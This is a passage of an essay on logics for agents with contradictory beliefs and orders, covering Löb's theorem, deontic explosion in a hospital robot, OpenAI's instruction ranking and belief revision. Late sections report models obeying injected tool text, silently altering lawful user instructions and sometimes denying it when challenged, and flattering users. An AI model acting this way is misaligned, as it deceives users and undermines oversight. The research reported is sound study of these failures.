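Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge. These assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If self-referential sentences are added, the agent knows every statement. Ahrenbach argues against excluding such sentences from the language, because people understand them easily and game theorists already use a self-referential notion of common knowledge. On that notion, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that it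 is common knowledge. Ahrenbach instead weakens the axioms about knowledge and belief.

Minimal logic does help an agent that assumes only that it will never prove absurdity, "□⊥ implies ⊥". By Löb's theorem, the agent then proves ⊥, and with explosion it would prove everything else too. In minimal arithmetic with ⊥ kept separate from 0 = 1, every negated statement follows, but 0 = 1 does not, because all the agent's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers when ⊥ is interpreted as true.

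An agent using minimal arithmetic can even assume that it will never prove 0 = 1, in the form "□(0 = 1) implies ⊥", and remain consistent. If ⊥ is read as true, this assumption and the laws of arithmetic are all true of the ordinary numbers, while 0 = 1 is false, so the agent never proves 0 = 1. That makes □(0 = 1) false, so the assumption is also true when ⊥ is read as false, and the agent never proves ⊥ either.

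Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for an agent using intuitionistic or classical arithmetic. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (Beklemishev and Shamkanov, 2016) proves a version that assumes nothing about what ⊥ entails. That version therefore covers minimal logic, but it concerns proofs of ⊥, not of 0 = 1. Being free to rule out a proof of 0 = 1 helps the agent little in practice, because the assumption is a negated statement. It adds no positive conclusions and never lets the agent infer A from the statement that A is provable.

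To trust all its proofs without proving everything, an agent would have to give up part of the reasoning that minimal logic keeps. Priest names two candidates, contraction and modus ponens. Beklemishev and Shamkanov show that contraction matters by constructing a small system without it in which Gödel's argument fails, even though the system has self-referential sentences. But Priest suspects that arithmetic without contraction could not prove many standard results about numbers, and he thinks giving up modus ponens is more promising.

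### The action an agent does not take

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, have considered agents that choose by proving what each action would lead to. Such an agent can reach a bad choice through its own reasoning.

Let A() be the number of the action that the agent takes and U() its score. Action 1 scores 5 and action 2 scores 10, so the agent should take action 2. Now consider two statements:

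- A() = 1 implies U() = 5.
- A() = 2 implies U() = 0.

The second statement is wrong about the game, but the two together are a reason to take action 1. Suppose for simplicity that the agent has no limit on how long it can search for a proof, and that it takes action 1 if it can prove both statements and action 2 otherwise.

If the agent proves the pair, it takes action 1 and scores 5, so the first statement is true. The second is also true, at least in classical logic, because its condition is false. The agent can reason this way about its own program, so it proves that if the pair is provable, the pair is true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves the pair, takes action 1 and scores 5 instead of 10.

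The second statement is true because its condition is false, so a logic without explosion might block it. Whether minimal logic blocks it depends on how the agent represents the other action.

Suppose first that ⊥ is separate and the second statement is "not (A() = 1) implies U() = 0". Once the agent has A() = 1, the condition implies ⊥, but ⊥ does not imply U() = 0. Both this statement and the correct one, "not (A() = 1) implies U() = 10", are false of the ordinary numbers when ⊥ is true, A() = 1 and U() = 5, so an agent that takes action 1 cannot prove either of them in minimal logic. It can still prove that the alternative scores 5, because U() = 5 already holds and so follows from any condition. That conclusion is wrong, since the alternative scores 10, but it does not make the alternative look worse than action 1.

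Even this limited success depends on how the engineer writes the rules of the game. The engineer might define the score as "5 if A() = 1, otherwise 10" and store the "otherwise" part as "not (A() = 1) implies U() = 10". The agent gets U() = 5 from A() = 1. If it also assumes "not (A() = 1)", it gets U() = 10, so 5 = 10. Every equation then follows, including U() = 0, and the false statement is provable again. The engineer can avoid this by listing the scores as equations, one for each action.

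If ⊥ means 0 = 1, then A() = 1 and "not (A() = 1)" directly give 0 = 1, which implies U() = 0.

The third version, which is the original, writes the other action positively, as A() = 2. Given A() = 1, assuming A() = 2 yields 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by U() gives U() = 0. ⊥ does not appear in the argument, so its meaning makes no difference.

| How the agent represents the other action | Meaning of ⊥ | Can it prove that the other action scores 0? |
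|---|---|---|
| not (A() = 1), with scores listed as equations | separate | no |
| not (A() = 1), with an "otherwise" rule for the score | separate | yes |
| not (A() = 1) | 0 = 1 | yes |
| A() = 2 | either | yes |

Relevant logic with ordinary arithmetic does not block the derivation of U() = 0 from A() = 2. Relevant logic rejects implications whose two parts are unrelated, but this derivation uses its assumption. The problem comes from treating "if I took action 2" as an implication whose condition conflicts with what the agent can prove about itself. A solution needs a different account of "if", or an agent that cannot prove which action it will take before it has chosen.

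### An agent that reasons in LP

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that builds other agents. In the *tiling* problem, a parent agent constructs a child that reasons by the same rules, and the child may construct another, like a row of tiles. Each agent acts only if it has proved that its action reaches the goal. To approve the child without predicting each of its actions, the parent has to infer A from the fact that the child can prove A. Because both use the same rules, the parent must accept "□A implies A" for every A.

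In 2015 a forum member called IAFF User 4 proposed using LP to escape Löb's theorem. *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)* describes a version of arithmetic based on LP that contains "□A implies A" for every A without becoming trivial. In the comments, a reader asked which step of Löb's proof fails. IAFF User 4 answered that some step must fail because the system is not trivial, and conceded that this reply was unsatisfactory.

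The author then offered two guesses. The first was that LP lacks the principle "if A, and A implies B, then B". But if "implies" is read as "not A or B", this principle is a theorem of LP, which lacks only the corresponding rule of inference. The second guess, which the author thought more likely, was that the system might lack sentences such as L.

Priest's account in Inference is more convincing. Some arithmetics based on paraconsistent logic prove everything that is true of the ordinary numbers, including the equivalence between L and "□L implies A", so the sentence L that Löb's proof needs is available. The proof fails because modus ponens fails, for example at line 9 if □L is both true and false.

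The same failure makes the parent's trust hard to use. The parent can accept both "□A implies A" and that the child has proved A, but LP does not let it infer A from the two. It has avoided Löb's theorem by losing the inference it wanted the trust for. A stronger "implies" that obeys modus ponens would restore the inference. But according to the draft, if this "implies" also obeys contraction and the principle about truth holds for it, Curry's paradox makes the system trivial.

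Another reader worried that the draft's agent takes an action if it can prove that the action achieves its goal, without checking whether it can also prove that the action fails to achieve it. A system based on LP may contain both proofs, which a consistent system could not. The reader suggested requiring the agent to also prove "not (the action implies that the goal fails)". The author agreed, because otherwise such agents "will be willing to do things that they can prove will not accomplish" the goal.

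The stricter test does not work in LP. Suppose the agent takes the action, and the statement that it achieves the goal is both true and false. Then "the action implies success" is both true and false, and so are "the action implies failure" and its negation. LP accepts statements with that value, so the agent passes the test while accepting that the action will fail. The test is described as requiring that "the action implies success" be *only* true, but negation in LP cannot express "only".

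If "A implies B" is read as "not A or B", then "not (the action implies failure)" is equivalent to "the agent takes the action and it succeeds". To pass the test, the agent would therefore have to prove that it will take the action before it has decided to take it.

The author mainly defended the system by arguing that almost everything of interest in it is consistent, so conflicting proofs should be rare. If so, most of the agent's proofs would be sound, but the agent could not tell whether any particular proof was one of them just by finding it. A reader asked for a class of statements that are guaranteed to be true if the system proves them. Without such a class, a proof that an action reaches the goal does not show that the action will reach it.

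## Contradictory instructions

An agent can receive contradictory orders as easily as contradictory reports. Suppose a nurse tells the delivery robot to take a parcel to ward 3, and the hospital's scheduling program sends it an order not to. When two sensors give contradictory readings about a door, someone can look at the door to see which sensor is wrong. A check like that can't resolve the conflict between the orders, because the robot really did receive both.

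The robot's beliefs about its orders do not contradict each other. Let W be the statement that the robot delivers the parcel to ward 3, and write O(W) for "the robot ought to make W true". The two orders are O(W) and O(not W). The negation of O(W) is "not O(W)", which means only that the robot has no duty to deliver. O(not W) is a different statement, so explosion does not apply to the two orders directly. The problem comes from the rules for reasoning about duties.

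### How two orders become a duty to do everything

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation. Its standard version has two rules that matter here:

- Combination: from O(A) and O(B), infer O(A and B).
- Inheritance: if B follows from A by logic alone, infer O(B) from O(A).

Both rules look harmless. A robot that ought to deliver a parcel and ought to collect a signature ought to do both, and if it ought to do both, it ought to deliver the parcel. But let X be the statement that the robot unlocks the medicine cupboard:

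1. O(W). (The nurse's order.)
2. O(not W). (The scheduling program's order.)
3. O(W and not W). (From lines 1 and 2, by combination.)
4. O(X). (From line 3, by inheritance, because "W and not W" entails X by explosion.)

X could be any statement, so the robot ought to do everything. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. The argument works even if the robot believes neither W nor "not W", because the contradiction is only in its duties.

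Standard deontic logic has a third principle, that nobody has a duty both to do something and not to do it. Under this principle, O(W) implies "not O(not W)", which contradicts the second order. The robot's beliefs are then inconsistent, and explosion lets it infer factual claims as well as duties, including that the ward is on fire. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, observes that such conflicts seem commonplace although they are impossible in the standard logic. An agent that may receive conflicting orders needs a logic without the third principle.

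### The same orders in minimal logic

Lines 1 to 3 are also valid if the robot reasons about its duties in minimal logic, but line 4 is not. In a counterexample, W and ⊥ are true, X is false, and a statement is a duty exactly when it is true. W and "not W" are then both duties. Combination and inheritance hold because the rules of minimal logic lead only from truths to truths. X is not a duty, so the two orders do not oblige the robot to unlock the cupboard.

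But "W and not W" still entails ⊥, and ⊥ entails every negated statement. By inheritance, the two conflicting orders about one parcel give the robot the duty O(not X) for every act X. It ought not to unlock the cupboard, return to its station, recharge or call for help. It also has the duty O(not not X), so it ought not to refrain from any act either.

A program that checks each action against a list of bans would probably freeze. Freezing is safer than unlocking the cupboard, but it is not always safe, because the robot may be blocking a fire door when the second order arrives. If a nurse then orders it to move, the new order only adds another conflict, because the robot already has a duty not to move.

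Some positive duties also become derivable again. Suppose an engineer stores the robot's speed rule as the order O(not P implies G), where P means that somebody is in the corridor and G that the robot goes at full speed. The conflict about the parcel yields O(not P), which combines with the speed rule to yield O(G), even when the robot has just seen somebody in the corridor. The engineer can avoid this by writing the rule as "not P implies O(G)". The robot then needs the belief "not P" to derive O(G), and the conflict gives it only the duty O(not P). Even this version fails if the robot's logic includes the third principle of standard deontic logic, because the conflicting orders then yield ⊥ among the robot's beliefs, and ⊥ entails "not P".

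### Refusing to combine duties

One remedy is to give up combination. O(W) and O(not W) can then both hold without entailing anything absurd. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, gives a model for such a logic, called P, in which some possible worlds are better than others. A is a duty if it is true in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. Standard deontic logic requires that any two worlds be comparable, but P does not. If a world where the robot delivers and a world where it does not are incomparable, W and "not W" can both be duties. Their conjunction cannot be a duty, because it is true in no world.

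P blocks both deontic explosion and the ban on every act, but it also blocks useful reasoning. Suppose the robot ought to take a second parcel to ward 3 or ward 5, and ought not to take it to ward 3. These orders do not conflict, and a person given them would take the parcel to ward 5. The robot cannot conclude that it ought to do so, because P does not let it combine the two orders. Minimal logic also blocks this conclusion, because the last step is a disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in minimal logic.

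An obvious compromise, combining duties only when they are consistent with each other, still allows William of Soissons's proof. From O(W), inheritance gives O(W or X). "W or X" is consistent with "not W", so the robot may combine them. Disjunctive syllogism then gives O(X), so the robot again ought to unlock the cupboard.

Minimal logic does not fix the compromise either, because disjunctive syllogism is still valid there when its conclusion is a negation. From O(W) the robot infers O(W or not X), combines this with O(not W), and concludes O(not X). It can reach this conclusion for every act X that it could refrain from while also not delivering the parcel, which covers nearly everything it can do.

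### Restricting inheritance

Another approach keeps combination and limits inheritance. In one version, a duty O(A) extends to the consequences of A only if A is permitted, meaning that the robot has no duty to the contrary ("not O(not A)"). The combined order "W and not W" is not permitted, because its negation is a theorem and the logic counts every theorem as a duty. Line 3 of the argument therefore still holds, but no further duties follow from it.

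The drawback is that the robot must establish that an ordered act is permitted before drawing any conclusion from the order. Suppose it ought to deliver a parcel to ward 5 and collect a signature. It cannot infer that it ought to deliver the parcel unless it knows that no other duty forbids doing both. A list of orders does not normally include this information. An adaptive logic can supply it by treating each duty as uncontested until the reasoning reveals a conflict.

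This remedy works poorly with minimal logic, because permission is a negated statement. If two sensors disagree about the east door, the robot's beliefs entail ⊥ and therefore "not O(not A)" for every A. Every duty then counts as permitted, including the combined order to deliver and not deliver. Inheritance applies to that order again, so a fault in a door sensor would turn a disagreement about one parcel into a ban on every act.

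A designer can instead keep both rules and reason about duties in a logic such as N4, in which a contradiction entails neither arbitrary statements nor arbitrary negations. The robot then has the impossible duty O(W and not W), but it doesn't acquire unrelated duties.

### Ranking the orders

These remedies all limit the damage, but none settles whether the robot should deliver the parcel. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) comes closer by using several rankings of worlds, one for each normative standard. The nurse's instructions could be one standard and the hospital's schedule another. "Ought" then has two general senses. In one, the robot ought to do whatever at least one standard requires, so it ought to deliver the parcel and also ought not to. In the other, it ought to do only what every standard requires, so it has no duty either way. Goble's models also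 allow the standards to be ranked, so if the schedule outranks the nurse's instructions, the robot should keep the parcel.

| Approach | Duty to do arbitrary things? | Ban on every act? | Settles whether to deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, classical or intuitionistic logic | yes | yes | no |
| Standard rules, minimal logic | only through some orders with negated conditions | yes | no |
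| No combination | no | no | no |
| Restricted inheritance, classical logic | no | no | no |
| Standard rules, N4 | no | no | no |
| Ranked orders | no, if the robot drops the outranked order | no, if the robot drops the outranked order | yes, if the ranks differ |

Only a ranking of the orders can guide the robot in choosing between them, because it adds information that O(W) and O(not W) leave out, such as who gave each order, when, or for what purpose. A logic that prevents triviality keeps the conflict from spreading to other duties, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer one order to the other.

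When neither order outranks the other, even what the robot *may* do is an open question. One could conclude that delivering and not delivering are both permitted, or that neither is. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins treat whether permissions follow from conflicting norms as a choice that anyone designing a logic for legal reasoning has to make. They treat inheritance as another such choice.

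### How OpenAI ranks instructions

Developers of language models have mostly chosen ranking. The best-documented example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 2025 sets out a *chain of command* with five levels of authority:

| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec only | nobody in the conversation |
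| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | the company building the application, or defaults in the Spec | OpenAI or the developer |
| User | the person using it, or defaults in the Spec | anyone above, or the user |
| Guideline | defaults in the Spec | anyone, even implicitly |

Text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards those that conflict with a higher-level instruction, those that a later instruction at the same level replaces, and those that look like mistakes. In one example, a developer has told the model to give a student only hints, and the student asks it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints.

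This procedure removes a conflict before the model draws any conclusions from its instructions, so deontic explosion cannot occur, whichever logic the model uses afterwards. It resembles the medieval practice of screening premises. The Spec also tells the model not to let a user's logical arguments change how it applies higher-level rules. This blocks a possible attack in which a user points to two clashing rules and argues that anything follows from them.

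Defaults prevent many conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to mock them. The Spec's rule against abuse ranks low, so the request should generally prevail. Such a rule works like "be polite unless told otherwise", so a contrary request sets it aside without contradicting it.

Ranking instructions by level and time leaves two hard cases. The first is a single message that contradicts itself. The 2025 text gives the example of a user who forgets a "not", and advises the model to ask before it does anything with serious consequences. The second is a clash between two root-level principles, for which the text prescribes inaction. This is sensible when both principles are prohibitions, as most root-level ones are, because a model can obey them all by doing nothing, but inaction would violate a principle that requires the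 model to act.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The chain of command is now part of the section on faithfulness. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two most recent versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

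The revision treats some conflicts between a user's earlier and later wishes less mechanically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example in which a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. The Spec counts it as a violation either to place the order, as if the later request simply replaced the earlier one, or to refuse outright. The model should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait before deciding. It thus treats both instructions as evidence of what the user wants and lets the user choose between them.

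The new version also adds a root-level principle that the model must support human oversight. It must pause or stop when people with the authority to order this tell it to, even if it is confident they are wrong. For the robot, a similar rule would mean that an order to stop always outranks orders about parcels. Under minimal logic alone, an earlier conflict would already have banned the robot from stopping.

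### Whether models follow the ranking

A ranking helps only if models follow it, and recent tests show that they often do not. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from sources of different rank. On average, models followed the system's instruction over the user's 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's over a tool output's only 69.6% of the time. The second figure is more worrying for agents, because they read a lot of text written by strangers. Several models resisted unauthorised actions more reliably than they resisted injected text that changed the language or factual content of their answers.

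A model may fail such a test because it cannot carry out the higher-ranked instruction even when nothing contradicts it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore tests each task in two versions, one with the higher-ranked instruction alone and one with a contradictory lower-ranked instruction added. The drop in compliance from the first version to the second measures the effect of the conflict.

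*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style, which a program can check. Some models tended to follow the system and some the user, while for others the source of an instruction made no difference. In the Gemma-4 family, the preference for system instructions grew with model size.

One of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user, but a simple linear test on its internal activity could predict which instruction it would follow. By adjusting that activity, the researchers raised its compliance with the system's instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%. This suggests that the model settles the conflict internally in a way that engineers could influence. The researchers tried the adjustment on only one small model and four conflicts, and a conflict about formatting may work differently from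 one about safety.

Rules that rank instructions by time also run into difficulties. *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026), a blogger's informal test, asked 19 models to end every reply with a fixed line and to allow no exceptions, even if the user later asked for one. In the 28th message, the user declared the test over and asked the models to drop the rule. Thirteen refused. If later instructions override earlier ones, they should have agreed, but the earlier instruction had told them in advance not to. The test used a single scenario and about one run per model, so it shows little about how common either response is. It does show that a ranking by time has to specify whether an instruction can forbid its own cancellation.

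### Contradictions within the published rules

A chain of command resolves conflicts between levels, but rules at the same level may also conflict. To find such cases, Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another and compared how different models responded. At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, the split was much sharper, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. Models violated their developers' specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios with high disagreement.

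The researchers reason that models trained on similar principles should not diverge so much unless the principles contain contradictions or ambiguities. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of this, because companies train their models differently. The violation rates are better evidence, because a model that faces two incompatible rules will break one whatever it does. But difficult cases would produce more violations even if the rules were consistent, so a person still has to read the rules to check each suspected contradiction.

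Models also break clear rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In March 2026 it published tests for measuring the gap (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026), and it reports broad improvement over successive models.

Outsiders can check a model against its ranking only if the developer publishes that ranking. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing, in a report on each model, how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

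### Conflicts that a model settles silently

Asking which order to follow works only if the agent reveals that it has found a conflict. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) studied a related case, in which a clear and lawful business instruction conflicts with the model's own judgment. Fifteen models each received 145 requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model passed if it did as asked or kept any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted how often the models weakened or altered an instruction without saying so.

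| Model | Silent changes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

These figures show that a capable model may put its own judgment ahead of a user's instruction without saying so. They do not measure how often models hide a choice between two contradictory instructions, because the requests contained none. A user who had not noticed a change would have had no reason to ask about it, but AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude changes over four turns of conversation. The model admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of these cases, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

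## The case for keeping explosion

Minimal logic and its rivals change the rules of inference so that a contradiction entails less. Other logicians would keep explosion. Some argue that a contradiction shows that at least one of the agent's beliefs is false, so the agent should revise its beliefs and keep its logic. Others argue that explosion, even if it is correct, never requires an agent to believe anything. If either argument succeeds, the robot can keep disjunctive syllogism and find its parcel by elimination.

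### Revising beliefs

The standard theory of repair is the AGM account, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent by the set of all statements that its beliefs entail in classical logic, and describes three ways to change that set:

- Expansion adds a statement and everything that then follows.
- Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that the rest no longer entail it.
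- Revision adds a statement A but keeps the beliefs consistent. The agent first contracts by "not A" and then expands by A.

An agent can usually contract its beliefs in more than one way. Suppose the robot believes C and "C implies M" but finds that it cannot move. To give up M, it has to give up C or the implication. AGM starts with the largest sets of the agent's beliefs that do not entail M. A *selection function* picks the best of these sets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected sets share. The theory requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent after revision by a consistent statement, but it does not determine whether the robot should give up C or the implication.

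If the door sensor reports D and the camera then reports "not D", revising by "not D" removes D, so the robot never holds both. If the selection function spares unrelated beliefs, the robot keeps C and "C implies M". It can still derive M, but not T, "not P" or G.

This works only if the robot notices the conflict when the second report arrives. Gogoladze (2016) points out in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* that work on belief revision usually assumes the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that AGM fails for beliefs that are already inconsistent, because AGM uses classical logic. Under explosion, a robot with conflicting reports about a door has the same AGM belief set as one with conflicting reports about a thermometer, and nothing in that set shows which belief to remove.

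### Reasoning from consistent parts

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a method that works on the beliefs an agent has stored, not on everything they entail. It uses *maximal consistent subsets*, which are consistent sets of stored beliefs that would become inconsistent if any other stored belief were added. The robot has two such subsets, one containing D and the other "not D", and both contain C, "C implies M" and "not P implies G". A conclusion is a *strong* consequence if every such subset entails it, and a *weak* consequence if at least one does.

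| Conclusion | From the subset with D | From the subset with "not D" | Strong consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | yes | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| T | no | no | no |
| not T | no | no | no |
| not P | no | no | no |
| G | no | no | no |

To check the last four rows, let C, M and P be true and G false. Each subset's beliefs are then all true for some value of D, whether T is true or false.

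A robot that accepts only strong consequences keeps every rule of classical logic within each subset, so it can find its parcel by disjunctive syllogism and diagnose a flat battery by contraposition. If two sensors disagree about whether someone is in the corridor, "not P" appears in only one subset. G is then only a weak consequence, so the robot stays slow. None of the monotonic logics considered earlier does all of this without extra marks or rules.

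The method also handles the conflicting distances that minimal logic could not. If the engineer protects the laws of arithmetic from removal, one subset contains the laser's reading of 3 metres and the other contains the sonar's reading of 5 metres. Both subsets entail that the obstacle is at most 5 metres away, so the rule for distances of at least 10 metres never applies.

Strictly speaking, the method is paraconsistent, because the robot's store contains both D and "not D" but T does not follow from it. A defender of classical logic can accept this description, since every derivation within a subset is classical. The method blocks T by restricting which beliefs the robot may use together.

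*Preservationism*, which Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings developed, divides the beliefs differently, into the smallest number of consistent groups that together contain them all. This number measures how badly the beliefs conflict, and for the robot it is two. A conclusion follows if, for every division into that many consistent groups, at least one group entails it. D and "not D" both follow, and T does not. But M does not follow either, because some divisions put C in one group and "C implies M" in the other.

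### What repair costs

The results of Rescher and Manor's method depend on how the agent records its beliefs. If the robot receives D and C in a single message and stores them as "D and C", the subset with "not D" loses C along with D. M is then no longer a strong consequence, although nobody has disputed the claim about the battery. An engineer can reduce this problem by splitting each message into its simplest parts.

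Each independent dispute also doubles the number of maximal consistent subsets, so a hospital with 20 disputed doors has 1,048,576 of them. Finding even one can be difficult, because no general test for consistency exists once the language contains "all" and "some". Without those words, consistency can be tested, but every known method can take exponential time.

When the agent finds a contradiction, it still has to decide what to drop. Gogoladze considers an agent with a finite list of beliefs that may contain contradictions it has not noticed. If it derives ⊥ and all its beliefs seem equally plausible, it may be unable to choose, or may drop a statement, add it again and get stuck in a loop. Gogoladze therefore has the agent store pieces of evidence and compute its beliefs from them, so that ⊥ stays out of the beliefs even when the evidence contains it. A similar robot could keep both door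 reports as evidence and believe neither until somebody checks the door.

### The paradox of the preface

In some sets of inconsistent beliefs, no belief is obviously wrong. In the paradox of the preface, a writer believes every claim in their book but also believes that the book contains an error. The writer could restore consistency only by giving up a belief that is very likely true.

The robot could face the same problem with its stock list. Suppose the list has 1,000 records, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The robot believes each record, but it also believes that at least one is wrong, since the chance that all are right is about 1 in 23,000.

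These 1,001 beliefs are jointly inconsistent, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. There are therefore 1,001 maximal consistent subsets, and each record is missing from one of them. No record is a strong consequence, so a robot that accepts only strong consequences would give up all 1,000 records, even though each is well supported. It would also come to believe that at most one record is wrong, because every subset entails this, but the chance of that being true is only about 1 in 2,000.

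Minimal logic does no better. The records, together with the statement that not all of them are right, entail ⊥, and therefore also "not P" and G. The robot would go at full speed because it had sensibly allowed for errors in its stock list.

### Degrees of belief

The robot can use conflicting reports without believing a contradiction if it assigns probabilities to claims instead of fully accepting or rejecting them. Suppose it starts with even odds that the east door is open. The sensor is right 95% of the time and the camera 90%, and their errors are independent. The sensor reports that the door is open, which multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19. The camera reports that it is closed, which divides them by 90/10, or 9. The odds become 19 to 9, a probability of about 68% that the door is open.

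Explosion remains valid on this approach but does no harm. The *uncertainty* of a statement is 1 minus its probability. In any classically valid inference, the uncertainty of the conclusion is no greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If C and "C implies M" each have an uncertainty of 1%, M has a probability of at least 98%. If "shelf 1 or shelf 2" has an uncertainty of 2% and "not shelf 1" has an uncertainty of 5%, the probability that the parcel is on shelf 2 is at least 93%.

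In William of Soissons's proof, D has an uncertainty of 32%, so "D or T" has at most 32%, and "not D" has 68%. The total is 100%, so the proof guarantees only that the probability of a fire is at least zero. This happens whatever the sensors report, because the uncertainties of a statement and its negation always add up to 100%. Probability therefore distinguishes the conclusion about the parcel from the conclusion about the fire, whereas accepting or rejecting disjunctive syllogism treats both the same way.

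It also resolves the paradox of the preface. An agent can consistently assign a probability of 99% to each stock record being right and 0.004% to all of them being right.

The approach fails when the robot is certain of something false. The probability of B given A is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A, which is undefined when A has probability zero. If the robot took the sensor's report as proof that the door was open, "the door is shut" would have probability zero, and the robot could not update its beliefs on finding the door shut. The engineer can avoid this by having the robot treat as certain only that the sensor *reported* an open door.

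A contradiction always has probability zero, however cautious the engineer is. Some theories, such as Karl Popper's, define conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero. But in those theories every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, so explosion still holds.

Probabilities can also conflict. Suppose one program gives D a probability of 0.7 and another gives "not D" 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so a robot that stores both figures as facts can derive 1.3 = 1, and then any equation, including that the corridor is empty with probability 1. To prevent this, the robot has to check that its probabilities are coherent, which is at least as hard as checking beliefs for consistency.

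Contradictions can also return when the robot turns probabilities back into plain beliefs. If it accepts every statement with a probability above 98%, it accepts each stock record and also that at least one of them is wrong. A classical theorem prover given these beliefs can then derive anything. A safer design uses the probabilities directly, for example by allowing full speed only if the chance that somebody is in the corridor is low enough.

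### Implication and inference

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to an earlier step in the argument against explosion. In the 1980s he distinguished implication, a relation between statements, from inference, a change in what somebody believes. Modus ponens concerns implication. C and "C implies M" entail M, but the rule does not require an agent that believes both to believe M. If the agent finds it cannot move, it should give up one of the two beliefs instead.

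*Explosion and the normativity of logic* (Steinberger, 2016) concludes that an argument critics often make against explosion probably fails. The argument assumes that people ought to believe what their beliefs entail. Most people have some inconsistent beliefs, so if explosion held, most people ought to believe everything. Critics consider this absurd and therefore reject explosion. Their argument needs a *bridge principle*, a rule that connects entailment with what someone should believe, and Steinberger bases his conclusion on a review of the candidates.

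| If someone's beliefs entail A, then that person ... | Difficulty for the argument |
|---|---|
| ought to believe A | sometimes the person should drop a belief instead; and since every belief entails itself, people ought to believe whatever they already believe |
| ought either to believe A or to drop a belief | someone with contradictory beliefs can comply by dropping one, so nothing absurd follows |
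| has a reason to believe A, which other reasons may outweigh | Steinberger finds this too strong in one respect and too weak in another |

The second principle is especially damaging to the argument. As the philosopher Diego Tajer explains, Steinberger holds that the argument loses its force once we recognise that people can always abandon a premise.

Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, defends the third principle. Steinberger objected that it is too strong, because it would give someone a reason to believe A whenever they could possibly believe something that entails A. Pinder replies that the principle applies only to what people actually believe. Steinberger also objected that it is too weak, because it never requires anyone to remove a contradiction. Pinder replies that other principles can do that, such as one that gives people a reason not to believe the negation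 of anything their beliefs entail.

Pinder's main example is Sandy, who has double-booked herself and believes both that she is going to the theatre on Monday night and that she is not. She has no views about Icelandic politics and no interest in it. If explosion holds, her beliefs about Monday entail that Sveinn Björnsson was president of Iceland, so she has a reason to believe it. They equally give her a reason to believe that he was not. Pinder thinks it more natural to say that she has neither reason than to say that the two cancel out. Reasons that always cancel out could never affect what she thinks or does, and it would not seem to Sandy that she had any.

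If this argument works, it also counts against minimal logic. In minimal logic, Sandy's contradictory beliefs entail that Sveinn Björnsson was *not* president of Iceland, and she has no more reason to believe that than to believe that he was. Pinder's argument therefore supports logics such as N4 or R, in which neither conclusion follows.

The same applies to a related argument about science. *In Pursuit of the Non-Trivial* (Caret 2019) argues that paraconsistent logic may best explain how scientists work with inconsistent theories. Physicists who used Bohr's model did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons, and a logic without explosion would explain why. But they did not infer arbitrary *negated* claims either, such as that electrons have no charge, and minimal logic cannot explain that.

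### Reasons that disappear when someone uses them

*Explosion and Reasoning* (Sgaravatti, 2025) answers both Pinder and Caret, who share a principle that combines two claims. The first is that holding a belief gives someone some reason to hold it, and the second is that people have reason to believe whatever follows from what they have reason to believe. Each claim has defenders, including Harman for the first, but Sgaravatti knows of nobody who explicitly defends both. Sgaravatti would reject the combined principle, and notes that a defender of explosion could accept a narrower one, that people have reason to believe whatever follows from a *consistent* subset of their beliefs.

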